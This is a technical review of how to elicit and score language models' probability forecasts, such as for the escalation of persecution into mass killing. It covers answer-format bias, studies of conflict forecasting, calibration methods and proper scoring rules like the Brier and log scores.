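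A common way to test for bias is to ask a model whether it approves of an action and, separately, whether it opposes it. A model with a settled view should answer yes to one question and no to the other. Huang also varied whether "yes" or "no" came first in the list of allowed answers. Averaging the results from the two orders measures the model's preference for one word, because any preference for a position in the list reverses with the order and cancels out. Half the difference between the two results measures the preference for a position.

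Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias in the flipped questions. On a scale where −1 means always answering no and +1 means always answering yes, it scored −0.91 when "yes" came first. Bias toward the word "no" accounts for −0.70 of that score, and bias toward the second option accounts for the other −0.21, which implies a score of −0.49 when "no" came first. Some of the model's replies had no readable answer, so these figures are less certain than the others.

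Flipping the question still can't separate a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for affirming, because "yes" always affirms what the question proposes. Huang therefore replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, and varied across trials which letter stood for the affirmative answer, which letter came first, and whether the question was about approving or opposing. Any preference for a letter or a position then averages out, but a preference for affirming the question, whatever it proposes, can remain. Huang calls this preference verdict attachment. A model with strong verdict attachment would tend to affirm both that a case of persecution is the prelude to genocide and that it is not.

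A flipped question can miss a large verdict attachment, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning. The model's score on the flipped questions was −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero, and the pull of the word was −0.03. Yet its verdict attachment was +0.42 (95% interval +0.27 to +0.58), the largest of any model in the study. These figures would fit a pull towards affirming and a pull away from the word "yes" that cancel out in a yes or no question. If so, an evaluator who replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters to avoid bias might raise this model's false-alarm rate.

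Reasoning before answering reduced some of these effects. It brought Sonnet 4.5's score on the flipped questions 0.70 closer to zero. GPT-5.6-Luna's score on those questions hardly changed as Huang requested more reasoning, but its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then to +0.22. Low reasoning settings often produced no reasoning, so an evaluator needs to check how much reasoning a model used.

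The effect of answer form was largest where a model was close to undecided. Huang describes this with a formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here p is the probability that the model endorses one of the two courses of action. The model's view of the dilemma, θ, ranges from −1 to 1, and Huang estimated it from ratings on several scales. The shift m is the effect of the answer's form, which raises p in one version of the question and lowers it in the other. The value of s is small for a model that switches abruptly from one answer to the other. With invented values of m = 0.3 and s = 0.2, a model with θ = 0 endorses the course 82% of the time in one version and 18% in the other. A model with θ = 0.9 endorses it more than 95% of the time in both.

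This matters for persecution accounts. When the controls resemble the escalating scenarios, many cases are close calls, and the form of the answer can change the verdict in those cases.

Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, extended the work to six languages and some newer models, including GPT-6 luna and GPT-6.1 sol. They collected 1.1 million replies from eight models about up to 105 short stories, most of which describe a possible moral wrong. All eight models leaned towards "no" in plain questions in all six languages. On average, models were about 22 percentage points less likely to judge an act wrong when asked "Was it wrong?" than when asked "Was it right?" The paper's average score of −0.11 is half that difference.

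A yes can also be hard to interpret. The opening yes or no conflicted with the next sentence in 3.3% of replies to plain questions. For negative questions such as "Wasn't it wrong?", the rate was 31.3% under a fixed rule that counted yes as "it was wrong". An evaluator who asks "Isn't this the prelude to genocide?" and counts each "yes" as an alarm may therefore record alarms that the rest of the reply contradicts.

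These results don't settle whether a yes or no question would make a model raise a genocide alarm more or less often. The format lowered the number of yes answers in most of the studies, but Hasan and colleagues found models that lean strongly towards yes, and verdict attachment can pull a model towards whatever the question proposes. None of the studies used persecution scenarios. The moral dilemmas and value statements have no later outcome to check the answers against, so they can show that a model's criterion has moved but not how well the model discriminates.

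### Yes or no forecasts of armed conflict

Conflict forecasts can be checked against outcomes, and Nemkova's test is the closest thing to a field trial of the binary alarm. Llama-3.3-70B answered yes every time for countries that Nemkova calls under-covered, which have no more than two English-language news articles per conflict event. GPT-4o answered no every time for over-covered countries, which have more than ten.

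Lu and colleagues and Braun tested five models, including the same two. In those tests, Llama-3.3-70B tended to oppose statements and reject legal classifications. A model's lean in one yes or no task is therefore a poor guide to its false-alarm rate in another.

The signal detection measure d′ is undefined for Llama's 210 identical answers because z(100%) is infinite. Researchers often add half a case to avoid this problem, as the perception study *Mistaking imagination for reality* did for hit rates of 100% and false-alarm rates of 0%. With that correction, Llama's d′ would be about −0.4, which would wrongly suggest that it had ranked the cases backwards. The value is negative only because the test had about three times as many controls as escalations.

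The other forecasts for the under-covered countries do allow a comparison. Nemkova gives precision (the share of alarms that proved correct) and hit rates, from which the false-alarm rate, d′ and c follow:

| Forecaster | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, country and period only | 60% | 72% | −0.32 | −0.42 |
| GPT-4o, with event counts | 15% | 22% | −0.27 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, with event counts | 40% | 31% | 0.23 | 0.38 |
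| Statistical model | 64% | 53% | 0.29 | −0.22 |
| "Deaths are already rising" rule | 40% | 27% | 0.36 | 0.44 |

The rule in the last row predicts escalation whenever deaths in the past 14 days were more than 1.3 times those in the 14 days before that. With 53 escalations, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.2, so none of the five is clearly different from zero. The criterion varies far more than d′. Adding event counts to the prompt lowered GPT-4o's false-alarm rate in these countries from 72% to 22%, with no real change in its discrimination. In the over-covered countries, the counts raised its false-alarm rate from zero to 21%.

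The event counts were also poor evidence for the question. Nemkova asked whether deaths would exceed 130% of their recent level, but the prompt included neither that level nor any death counts. The statistical model had both, along with the trend over the past 30 days. Nemkova acknowledges that the statistical model used richer data and that the language models might have done better with death counts. The comparison therefore can't support her broader claim that the language models are limited by how they read the evidence rather than by the evidence itself.

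Her claim that language models "do not forecast conflict—they categorize it" has better support. Her results for each country imply that Llama, given only the country and period, gave the same answer for all of a country's 30 cases in 18 of the 22 countries. For instance, it always answered yes for Haiti, Mali, Sudan and Ukraine, and always no for Colombia and Lebanon, where it missed all 14 escalations. GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 14 countries.

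Over the full test, Llama's yes or no answers caught 83% of all escalations, with a false-alarm rate of 66%. This gives a moderate d′ of 0.57, compared with 0.65 for the statistical model. Nearly all of Llama's discrimination came from distinguishing countries with more frequent escalations from those with fewer, and hardly any from distinguishing periods within the same country. A model could pass a test on persecution in the same way, by associating some countries with atrocities. An evaluator can guard against this by including several periods from the same country, only some of which led to mass killing.

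Without probabilities, we don't know whether the models could have ranked the periods within a country. Nemkova also warns that the pattern may not hold for newer models or models that reason before answering.

*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, an older study that Nemkova co-wrote, reports only accuracy and averages over its four labels, which isn't enough to calculate false-alarm rates. Even these figures can be misleading. Without any added information, GPT-4 chose the correct label for Sudan in 74.6% of months. But its average hit rate over the four labels was exactly 25%, as it would be if the model had given the same label every month, and the other published scores also fit that pattern.

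In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) gave the same two models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, much more evidence: 60 days of conflict data, economic and social indicators, and the risk scores of two statistical models. The question was whether deaths over the next 14 days would exceed 130% of the recent level. The 310 cases came from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, and 65 of them escalated.

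Asking the models to reflect on their first forecast changed their answers but did not make them more informative. The published scores imply that Llama's hit rate rose from 38% to 51% and its false-alarm rate from 37% to 51%, so its d′ stayed at about zero. GPT-4o first answered no to almost every case, catching one escalation and raising five or six false alarms. After reflection, its hit rate was 35% and its false-alarm rate 33%. The similarity between these changes is hard to see from the share of correct alarms or the F1 score. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.028 to 0.272 while its d′ stayed close to zero.

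In another procedure, Llama chose one of seven descriptions of its uncertainty, such as "conflicting sources" or "low-quality data", and then received an instruction matched to that choice by a fixed rule, such as to compare the sources. Its hit rate reached 68%, with a false-alarm rate of 50%, so d′ rose to about 0.45. Unlike simple reflection, this procedure seems to have improved discrimination. Nemkova and Indukuri call the evidence suggestive because the advantage over simple reflection was not statistically significant. In 12 other countries, the procedure had a slightly lower F1 score than simple reflection.

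This study also recorded the models' confidence, which could in principle reveal a ranking of cases that yes or no answers hide. Nemkova and Indukuri rescaled Llama's confidence to fit the outcomes and calculated Brier scores of 0.165 to 0.166 under all six versions of the procedure. A forecaster who gave every case the overall escalation rate of 21% would score 0.166, so Llama's rescaled confidence contained almost no information about which cases would escalate. This is only weak evidence against a hidden ranking, because a model may report its confidence in whichever answer it has just given. A model that is 80% sure of a no and one that is 80% sure of a yes would then both report 80%, although the first puts the chance of escalation at only 20%.

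## Ways of getting a probability from a language model

Someone evaluating accounts of persecution needs the probability that the persecution will escalate, but most research on calibration in language models studies the probability a model assigns to its own answers being correct.

### Confidence in an answer and the probability of an event

Asking a model how likely its answer is to be correct takes a different prompt from asking how likely an event is. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models first answered a question and then had to give a number from 0 to 100 "based on how likely your answer is to be correct". For an event, as in the question about the registry case, the model can give a probability without answering another question first.

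If yes means "mass killing will happen", a yes with confidence c implies a probability of c, and a no with confidence c implies a probability of 1 − c. But a model asked whether persecution is the prelude to genocide may say yes because a 30% risk seems to justify an alarm, and may be 90% sure that yes was the right answer. An evaluator who read the 90% as the risk of mass killing would report three times the model's estimate.

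Studies of confidence mostly use quizzes and mathematics problems, where a model that knows the subject should be close to 100% sure. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these from tasks where the input does not determine the outcome, so two people with identical records may fare differently. Accounts of persecution belong in the second group. Even a perfect forecaster would often answer 5% or 30%, so a habit of answering 95% would make a model's forecasts very inaccurate, though it does little harm on an easy quiz. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) is one of the few studies of the probability that something is true in a described situation.

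Overconfident answers can lead to missed warnings as well as false alarms. A model that is too sure of a "no" underestimates the risk and so misses escalating scenarios.

### Five methods

Each prompt in the table begins with the account of the registry and the question about 1,000 deaths within two years. The outputs are made up so that every method gives 30%, but in practice the methods often disagree.

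| Method | End of the prompt | Output | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | "Give the probability as a percentage." | 30% | 1 |
| Token probabilities | "Answer yes or no." | Probability that the answer begins with "yes": 0.24; with "no": 0.56 | 1 or 2 |
| Share of yes | "Answer yes or no." | Yes in 6 of 20 separate conversations | 20 |
| Weighted estimates | "Give five estimates, with weights that add up to 1." | 10% (0.1), 20% (0.3), 30% (0.3), 40% (0.2), 60% (0.1) | 1 |
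| Interval | "Give the probability and a range that you are 90% sure contains it." | 30%, between 10% and 55% | 1 |

Asking the model to write a number, called a verbalized probability, takes the least computation. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that it needs only one call and no access to the model's inner workings. The model can also reason about the account before it writes the number. Weighted estimates and intervals also need only one call, but the answer is slightly longer.

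Token probabilities come from the way a model produces text. It writes in small units called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The evaluator reads off the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the start of the answer and ignores the rest:

probability = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)] = 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.56) = 30%

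The remaining 0.20 is the probability of other openings, such as "It". The order of the options can affect the result, so Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the two results, which takes two calls per question.

This is the only one of the five methods that needs access to token probabilities. Evaluators have that access when they run the model on their own computers, but a commercial service may return only the text.

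The share of yes answers over repeated runs can serve as an estimate of the model's probability of answering yes. Chat services normally pick each token partly at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often, so the same prompt can produce a yes in one conversation and a no in the next. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At zero, every run gives much the same answer, so the share doesn't measure the probability. The method takes many runs because small samples are imprecise. When the true share is 30%, twenty runs have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and it takes 525 runs to reduce this to 2 points. Low probabilities are even harder to estimate. A model with a 1.5% chance of answering yes will give twenty noes in a row about three times in four.

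Repeated runs may have an advantage over token probabilities when the model reasons before answering. The reasoning tends to end in a verdict, and the final yes or no only repeats it, so the probability of that token will probably be close to 0 or 1. Separate runs can follow different lines of reasoning and reach different verdicts.

More seriously, the results of both methods also depend on the model's criterion. A forecaster who puts the risk at 30% in every run would score 0% with a criterion of 50% and 100% with a criterion of 20%.

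Whether token probabilities resemble risks depends on how developers train the model. A base model is trained only to predict the next token in existing texts, and it does this best by matching frequencies. If 30% of the texts that begin in a certain way continue with "yes", its best prediction for "yes" is 30%. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and hold conversations, which is called instruction tuning. This training rewards good answers and does less to make the model match frequencies.

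### Predicting incomes from census data

Cruz and colleagues tested how much this matters, using 17 models and US census data. In their main task, a model received ten facts about a person, such as age, sex and place of birth, and judged whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. The test covered 160,000 people, whom the prompts described as US residents in 2018.

One version of the prompt offered two answers, A and B, and the researchers used the probabilities the model assigned to those tokens. The other asked for the probability as a number between 0 and 1. The table shows results for five of the nine instruction-tuned models. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's probabilities and how often the event happened among cases with similar probabilities.

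| Model | Calibration error, token probabilities | Calibration error, written number | AUROC, token probabilities | AUROC, written number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Yi 34B | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

Written numbers were better calibrated than token probabilities for every one of the nine models except Yi 34B, but most models ranked people slightly less accurately with them. Instruction tuning had pushed the token probabilities towards 0 and 1, while those of base models stayed around 0.5. For Llama 3 70B, tuning left the AUROC at 0.86 but turned slight underconfidence into strong overconfidence. The tuned version of Mixtral 8x7B gave more extreme probabilities than its base version even when the prompt contained only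 a person's race and place of birth, which can't determine anyone's income.

By token probability, the tuned Gemma 7B rated nearly everyone as a high earner, so a yes or no test would have shown a false-alarm rate close to 100%. Its accuracy was only 37%, but its AUROC was 0.84, higher than the 0.79 of a simple statistical model that Cruz and colleagues had fitted to 1.5 million other people. A model that always answers yes may therefore still rank cases well, as Llama could have done in Nemkova's conflict test.

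The researchers began each written answer with "0." and then took the most likely next digit twice, so the models could not reason before giving a number. The written numbers in this experiment therefore differed somewhat from what a chat user would get.

### Results from newer models

No study appears to have repeated this comparison of calibration on models from 2025 or 2026. Ren and colleagues extended the work on token probabilities to 31 datasets from fields such as finance, medicine and transport, but they used models from the same generation, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The median calibration error was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model.

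The errors often differed from the kind Cruz and colleagues had found. On many datasets, a model's probabilities were almost all too high or almost all too low, even when it ranked the cases well. Ren and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble matching their probabilities to how common the outcome is. A model that assumed too high a base rate for mass killing would likewise overestimate the probability in almost every case.

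Performance also varied between questions about the same dataset. Ren and colleagues had the models predict other facts in each dataset as well as the main outcome. Only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's AUROC came from differences between datasets, and the rest came from differences between questions. A model that forecasts battle deaths well may therefore forecast mass killing poorly.

*TRIAGE* (2026) compares the two methods on newer models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, in predicting deaths in 3,228 hospital cases. The written numbers clustered on a few values, while the token probabilities separated the cases more finely. The researchers chose token probabilities as their risk score for this reason and because training on past cases directly adjusts the token probability of the correct answer. Finer distinctions can improve a ranking, which fits the small advantage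 in discrimination that Cruz and colleagues found. Whether written numbers are still better calibrated remains open.

Studies of confidence in answers don't settle whether token probabilities or written percentages are better calibrated. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six open chat models whether each of the four possible answers to a quiz question was correct. For all six, the token probability of "true" was better calibrated than a written percentage, the reverse of the census result. Llama 3.1 70B had a calibration error of 0.11 with the token probability and 0.41 with the written percentage. The task may explain the reversal, because three of the four answers were always wrong, so a habit of writing high percentages increased the error.

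*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports results from a text-labeling task. For three small models, the calibration error was about 0.4 for written confidence, 0.46 to 0.65 for the token probability of "true", and 0.08 to 0.15 for the average probability of the tokens in the label itself. The written confidence of two newer models, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, had an error of about 0.3. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that these signals are not interchangeable and that every evaluation should state which one it tests.

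Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the same answer comes from the user. The difference averaged 18 percentage points when the models wrote their confidence as a percentage. An evaluator who asks whether an account is the prelude to genocide, and then asks for a probability in the same conversation, may therefore get a number biased towards the model's first answer. Asking the two questions in separate conversations avoids this.

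### Why written numbers cluster

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 95 in 42% of cases and was right in 85% of those. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those.

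Clustering harms discrimination because it creates ties. Suppose that the invented model from the first section, which ranked all sixteen pairs of scenarios correctly, could write only 15%, 60% or 85% and always chose the nearest:

| | Original probabilities | Clustered probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating scenarios | 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% | 85%, 85%, 60%, 60% |
| Controls | 55%, 40%, 20%, 10% | 60%, 60%, 15%, 15% |

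Four pairs are now tied, and the AUROC falls from 1.0 to 0.875. No threshold separates the two groups any longer. Counting 60% or more as an alarm gives four hits and two false alarms, and any higher threshold gives at most two hits.

Changing the scale has had mixed results. In Dai and Wang's tests, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. For Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, their measure of this, adjusted for the difficulty of the task, rose from 0.82 to 0.89. But each step on the shorter scale is worth five percentage points, so a model can't use it to express a 2% risk of mass killing. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found the opposite effect in problems where Bayes' rule gives the correct probability. When the facts were stated as percentages, scales ending at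 13 or 15 raised the average error of four models by about 7 points compared with a scale ending at 100.

When language models state their confidence in an answer, they mostly give high numbers. Wang and colleagues sampled three open models on mathematics problems, and fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5. Even wrong answers came with high confidence. The researchers then trained one of the models with rewards for accurate confidence, but the clustering remained. They attribute this to the training, which strengthens or weakens only the numbers a model tries, so a model that hardly ever writes 30% gets almost no chance to learn when 30% would be right. The trained model's success rate was 39.1% lower on a harder set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

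How confident a model appears seems to depend partly on how it reports its confidence. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model that faced uncertain scenarios wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, but in 80% when it had to choose a number on a short scale. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence changed when models chose from five labels, such as "mostly guessing", instead of writing a number from 0 to 100.

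Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced inflated confidence to a small set of components in two models with about three billion parameters each. Adjusting these components reduced one model's calibration error on a set of factual questions from 0.49 to 0.11. Lowering all of an overconfident model's confidence estimates can also reduce its error, so this result doesn't prove that the model became better at recognizing its mistakes. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which the developers of most commercial models don't provide.

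Probabilities of events probably cluster too, as the written numbers in *TRIAGE* did, but not necessarily at high values. The models in Kauk's study mostly gave low numbers for the risk from AI. Their median was 10%, and some of their close agreement may come from a shared preference for round numbers.

### Several estimates in one answer

Asking a model for several weighted estimates instead of one may not get around its tendency to favour certain numbers. It made almost no difference in an example Jhang gives from GPT-6.1 sol, an OpenAI model. The prompt described a keen hiker who records every bird species he sees, and the question was how likely he was to both drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. When asked for one number, the model gave 2%. When asked for five estimates with weights, it gave 0.5% (0.15), 1% (0.30), 2% (0.30), 3% (0.15) and 5% (0.10), which have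 a weighted average of 1.925%.

It made a considerable difference in a larger experiment. Jhang gave four models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 26B, two kinds of problem with a correct numerical answer. One kind required Bayes' rule. The other required combining the success rates of two groups, which some versions stated as failure rates. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| What the prompt asked for | Bayes' rule | Two groups |
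|---|---|---|
| One number | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| A calculation in steps, then one number | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

On the Bayesian problems, asking for weighted estimates raised the error by 2.75 points compared with asking for several unweighted ones, and roughly doubled it compared with asking for a single number. When Jhang ignored the weights and took a plain average of the same estimates, the error was almost unchanged at 10.56, so the weighted averaging did not cause the increase. Asking for weights seems to have led the models to write worse estimates. On the two-group problems, however, asking for several estimates, with or without weights, worked much better than asking for a single number, so neither approach is better in general.

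The effect also depends on the model. In another experiment, Jhang told models that an event had happened and then asked for its probability, so the correct answer was 100%. Asking for five weighted estimates raised the error of gpt-oss-120b by 10.7 points and lowered that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 4.2 points. Asking for a spread of estimates can pull the average away from 0% or 100%, because estimates can miss those values in only one direction. For an event as rare as mass killing, this would overstate the risk. Jhang did not test whether this explains the result.

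Step-by-step calculation worked best in the table because the problems included all the numbers. The model would have to estimate both the base rate and the strength of the evidence from an account of persecution. Separating the two can increase a model's error even when the numbers are given. Jhang asked five models to write down a starting probability, the shift that the evidence justified and a final estimate. On Bayesian problems, the error of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 fell from 24 to 17 points, but that of GPT-4o mini rose from 16 to 25.

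### Repeated questions and stated ranges

Asking for the same written number several times and averaging the answers is a simpler use of extra calls. Kauk ran every model five times, at each reasoning setting it offered, and calculated a reliability of 0.54 for a single run. This means that 54% of the variation in the answers came from stable differences between models and settings, and the other 46% from chance differences between runs. The reliability of the average of k runs follows from a standard formula, where r is the reliability of one run:

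reliability = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

For five runs this gives 0.85, the figure Kauk reports. Ten runs would raise it only to 0.92. Together with the spread between models, these figures imply that a typical model's answer varied by roughly 4 percentage points from run to run, which is a lot when the median is 10%. If answers about persecution vary as much, an evaluator with a threshold of 10% could get an alarm in one run and none in the next.

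Averaging removes chance variation but not an error that every run shares. Kauk's question came word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, and the models may have seen the published results in training. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Their median answer of 10% fell between the researchers' median of 5% and mean of 16.2%. Kauk concludes that the 10% is unlikely to be an independent judgment. A model asked about India could similarly repeat the Early Warning Project's published 7.5%. That number would be reasonable, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model could assess an account of persecution.

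One way to check a model's estimates is to vary the information it gets and see whether they change. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) asked models to estimate how often various AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. Each estimate averaged five runs in which the model played different experts. With full information, the estimates of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 missed the true rates by about 5 points on average. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmarks, the estimates no longer tracked the true rates well, and on two of the three benchmarks the correlation turned negative. Most of the improvement with full information came from the agents' names, so the models relied heavily on what they already knew about those agents. If forecasts of mass killing depend on country names in the same way, tests on accounts that disguise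 the country will understate how well a model does on real ones.

The models in this study also gave a range for each estimate. The estimates were well calibrated, but the ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading the ranges as calibrated confidence intervals.

Kauk also asked for a 90% range. With maximum reasoning, the top of the range was 2.7 points higher than with medium reasoning, while the estimate hardly moved. A range can thus include worse cases that a single number leaves out. But Lorenz and Fritz could check their ranges only because a success rate over many tasks can be measured. We can't tell from a single country's outcome whether its risk was 10% or 55%.

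## Scoring probabilities with proper scoring rules

Over many cases, an evaluator can measure how close a model's forecasts came to what happened. A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty, based on the stated probability and the outcome. The evaluator averages the penalties, and a lower average is better. (Some publications reverse the sign, so that higher is better.)

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

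Two rules are in common use. For a stated probability p and an outcome y, coded 1 if mass killing follows and 0 if it doesn't, the penalties are:

Brier score: (p − y)²

Logarithmic score: −ln(p) if y = 1, and −ln(1 − p) if y = 0

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) credits the Brier score to a 1950 paper by Brier and the log score to a 1952 paper by Good. The log score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

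| Stated probability | Brier, mass killing follows | Brier, none follows | Log, mass killing follows | Log, none follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | infinite | 0 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

In the invented set of eight scenarios, the model's 90% for the first escalating scenario gives a penalty of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and its 55% for the first control gives a penalty of 0.55² = 0.3025. The eight penalties add up to 0.8125, so the model's Brier score is 0.102. Its log score is 0.354. A model that assigned 50% every time would have a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.693.

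Some publications add the squared errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles every Brier score. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) uses a scale from 0 to 2, on which a forecaster who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions gets 0.5.

### Why the Brier score is proper

A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster who believes the probability is q can't expect a better score by reporting some other number. It is *strictly proper* if every other number has a worse expected score. If the forecaster reports p, the Brier penalty is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so its expected value is:

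q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the report. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the expected penalty is smallest when the forecaster reports q. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper. A forecaster who puts the risk of mass killing at 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 30%, 0.22 for 40%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for 0%.

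The log score is also strictly proper. Its expected penalty, −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is smallest where q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which holds only at p = q.

The Brier score penalizes small errors lightly. Hoessly (2025) points out in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that being wrong by ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the expected score, whatever the true risk. Even perfect forecasts don't score 0 unless every true probability is 0% or 100%. Hoessly, who writes about medical predictions, treats a score of exactly 0 as a possible sign of an error. In a test on historical persecution, a score close to 0 would suggest that the model had recognized the cases.

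Although a language model gains nothing from a good score when it answers a single question, propriety matters because evaluators use scores to choose between models and prompts, and developers use them in training. An improper rule could lead an evaluator to choose a prompt that makes a model exaggerate.

### Absolute error and right-or-wrong marking

The absolute error, |p − y|, looks like a simpler alternative to the squared error, but *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives it as an example of an improper rule. Its expected value is:

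q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p

The expected penalty is a straight line in p. If q is below 50%, the line rises with p, so the best report is 0%. If q is above 50%, the line falls, so the best report is 100%. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 30% and 0.30 for reporting 0%.

The eight scenarios show the effect. The second row of the table rounds each of the model's probabilities to the nearer of 0% and 100%, and the third row counts the model's yes answers as 100% and its no answers as 0%.

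| Forecasts | Brier score | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities as stated | 0.102 | 0.281 |
| Probabilities rounded to 0% or 100% | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Yes or no answers | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The stated probabilities have the largest absolute error, larger even than that of the yes or no answers, which include two false alarms. Rounding the probabilities cuts their absolute error by more than half, even though it discards all of the model's stated uncertainty.

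Marking answers right or wrong has a similar effect. If an evaluator counts a forecast as right whenever it falls on the correct side of 50%, a forecaster who believes 30% does equally well by reporting 0%, 30% or 49%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes this rule as proper but not strictly proper, because it gives the same score to all forecasts on the same side of the threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) similarly argues that a confident guess is always the better strategy on the tests developers use to compare models, because right-or-wrong marking gives no credit for "I don't know". Under such marking, the best guess for an account with a 30% risk of mass killing is "no".

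*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) examines the gambling score, an improper rule that researchers have used in real forecasting experiments. It treats each forecast as a bet and shares out the winnings among the forecasters. With three or more forecasters, the score can favour those who depart from the average. Suppose the true risk is 10% and two of three forecasters report 20%. By the published formula, the third expects to win 0.032 by reporting 10%, but 0.038 by reporting 0%. An evaluator who ranked several language models this way could pick one that understates the risk. The Brier and log scores avoid the problem because each forecaster's score does not depend on the others' forecasts.

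### Reading a yes as 100%

The yes or no answers in the eight-scenario example have a Brier score of 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time. This comparison may be unfair to the model, because the evaluator chose to read "yes" as 100% when the model did not express certainty. If the model answers yes whenever the risk is above 30%, its two false alarms may have been reasonable, but reading them as 100% gives each the largest possible Brier penalty and would make the log score infinite.

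Other ways of reading yes and no as probabilities give much better scores. Four of the six accounts with a yes escalated, and neither of the two with a no did. Reading "yes" as 67% and "no" as 0% gives a Brier score of 0.167, the best possible here for any fixed pair of values. The other invented model from the first section, which attached 70% to every yes and 15% to every no, scores 0.173. Both scores are worse than 0.102, because a yes or no answer can't distinguish an account with a 90% risk from one with a 55% risk, but they are much closer to it than 0.25 is.

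The 67% relies on hindsight, so an evaluator who wants to score yes or no answers as probabilities should estimate the two values from one set of accounts and apply them to another. The evaluator can instead turn the probabilities into alarms, which requires a threshold that reflects how bad misses and false alarms are.

### Why controls need escalating cases beside them

Testing a model only on controls, even just to measure false alarms, rewards it for answering 0% to every account, because the Brier penalty is p² when y is always 0. In the example, the average penalty on the four controls is 0.128, and a model that always answered 0% would score zero. Over all eight scenarios, that model's average penalty would be 0.5, twice that of a model that always answered 50%.

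Scoring only the disasters creates the opposite problem. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how, if people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, forecasters do best by predicting one every time. The paper gives the example of the Italian scientists convicted of manslaughter in 2012 for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake. The scientists were later acquitted.

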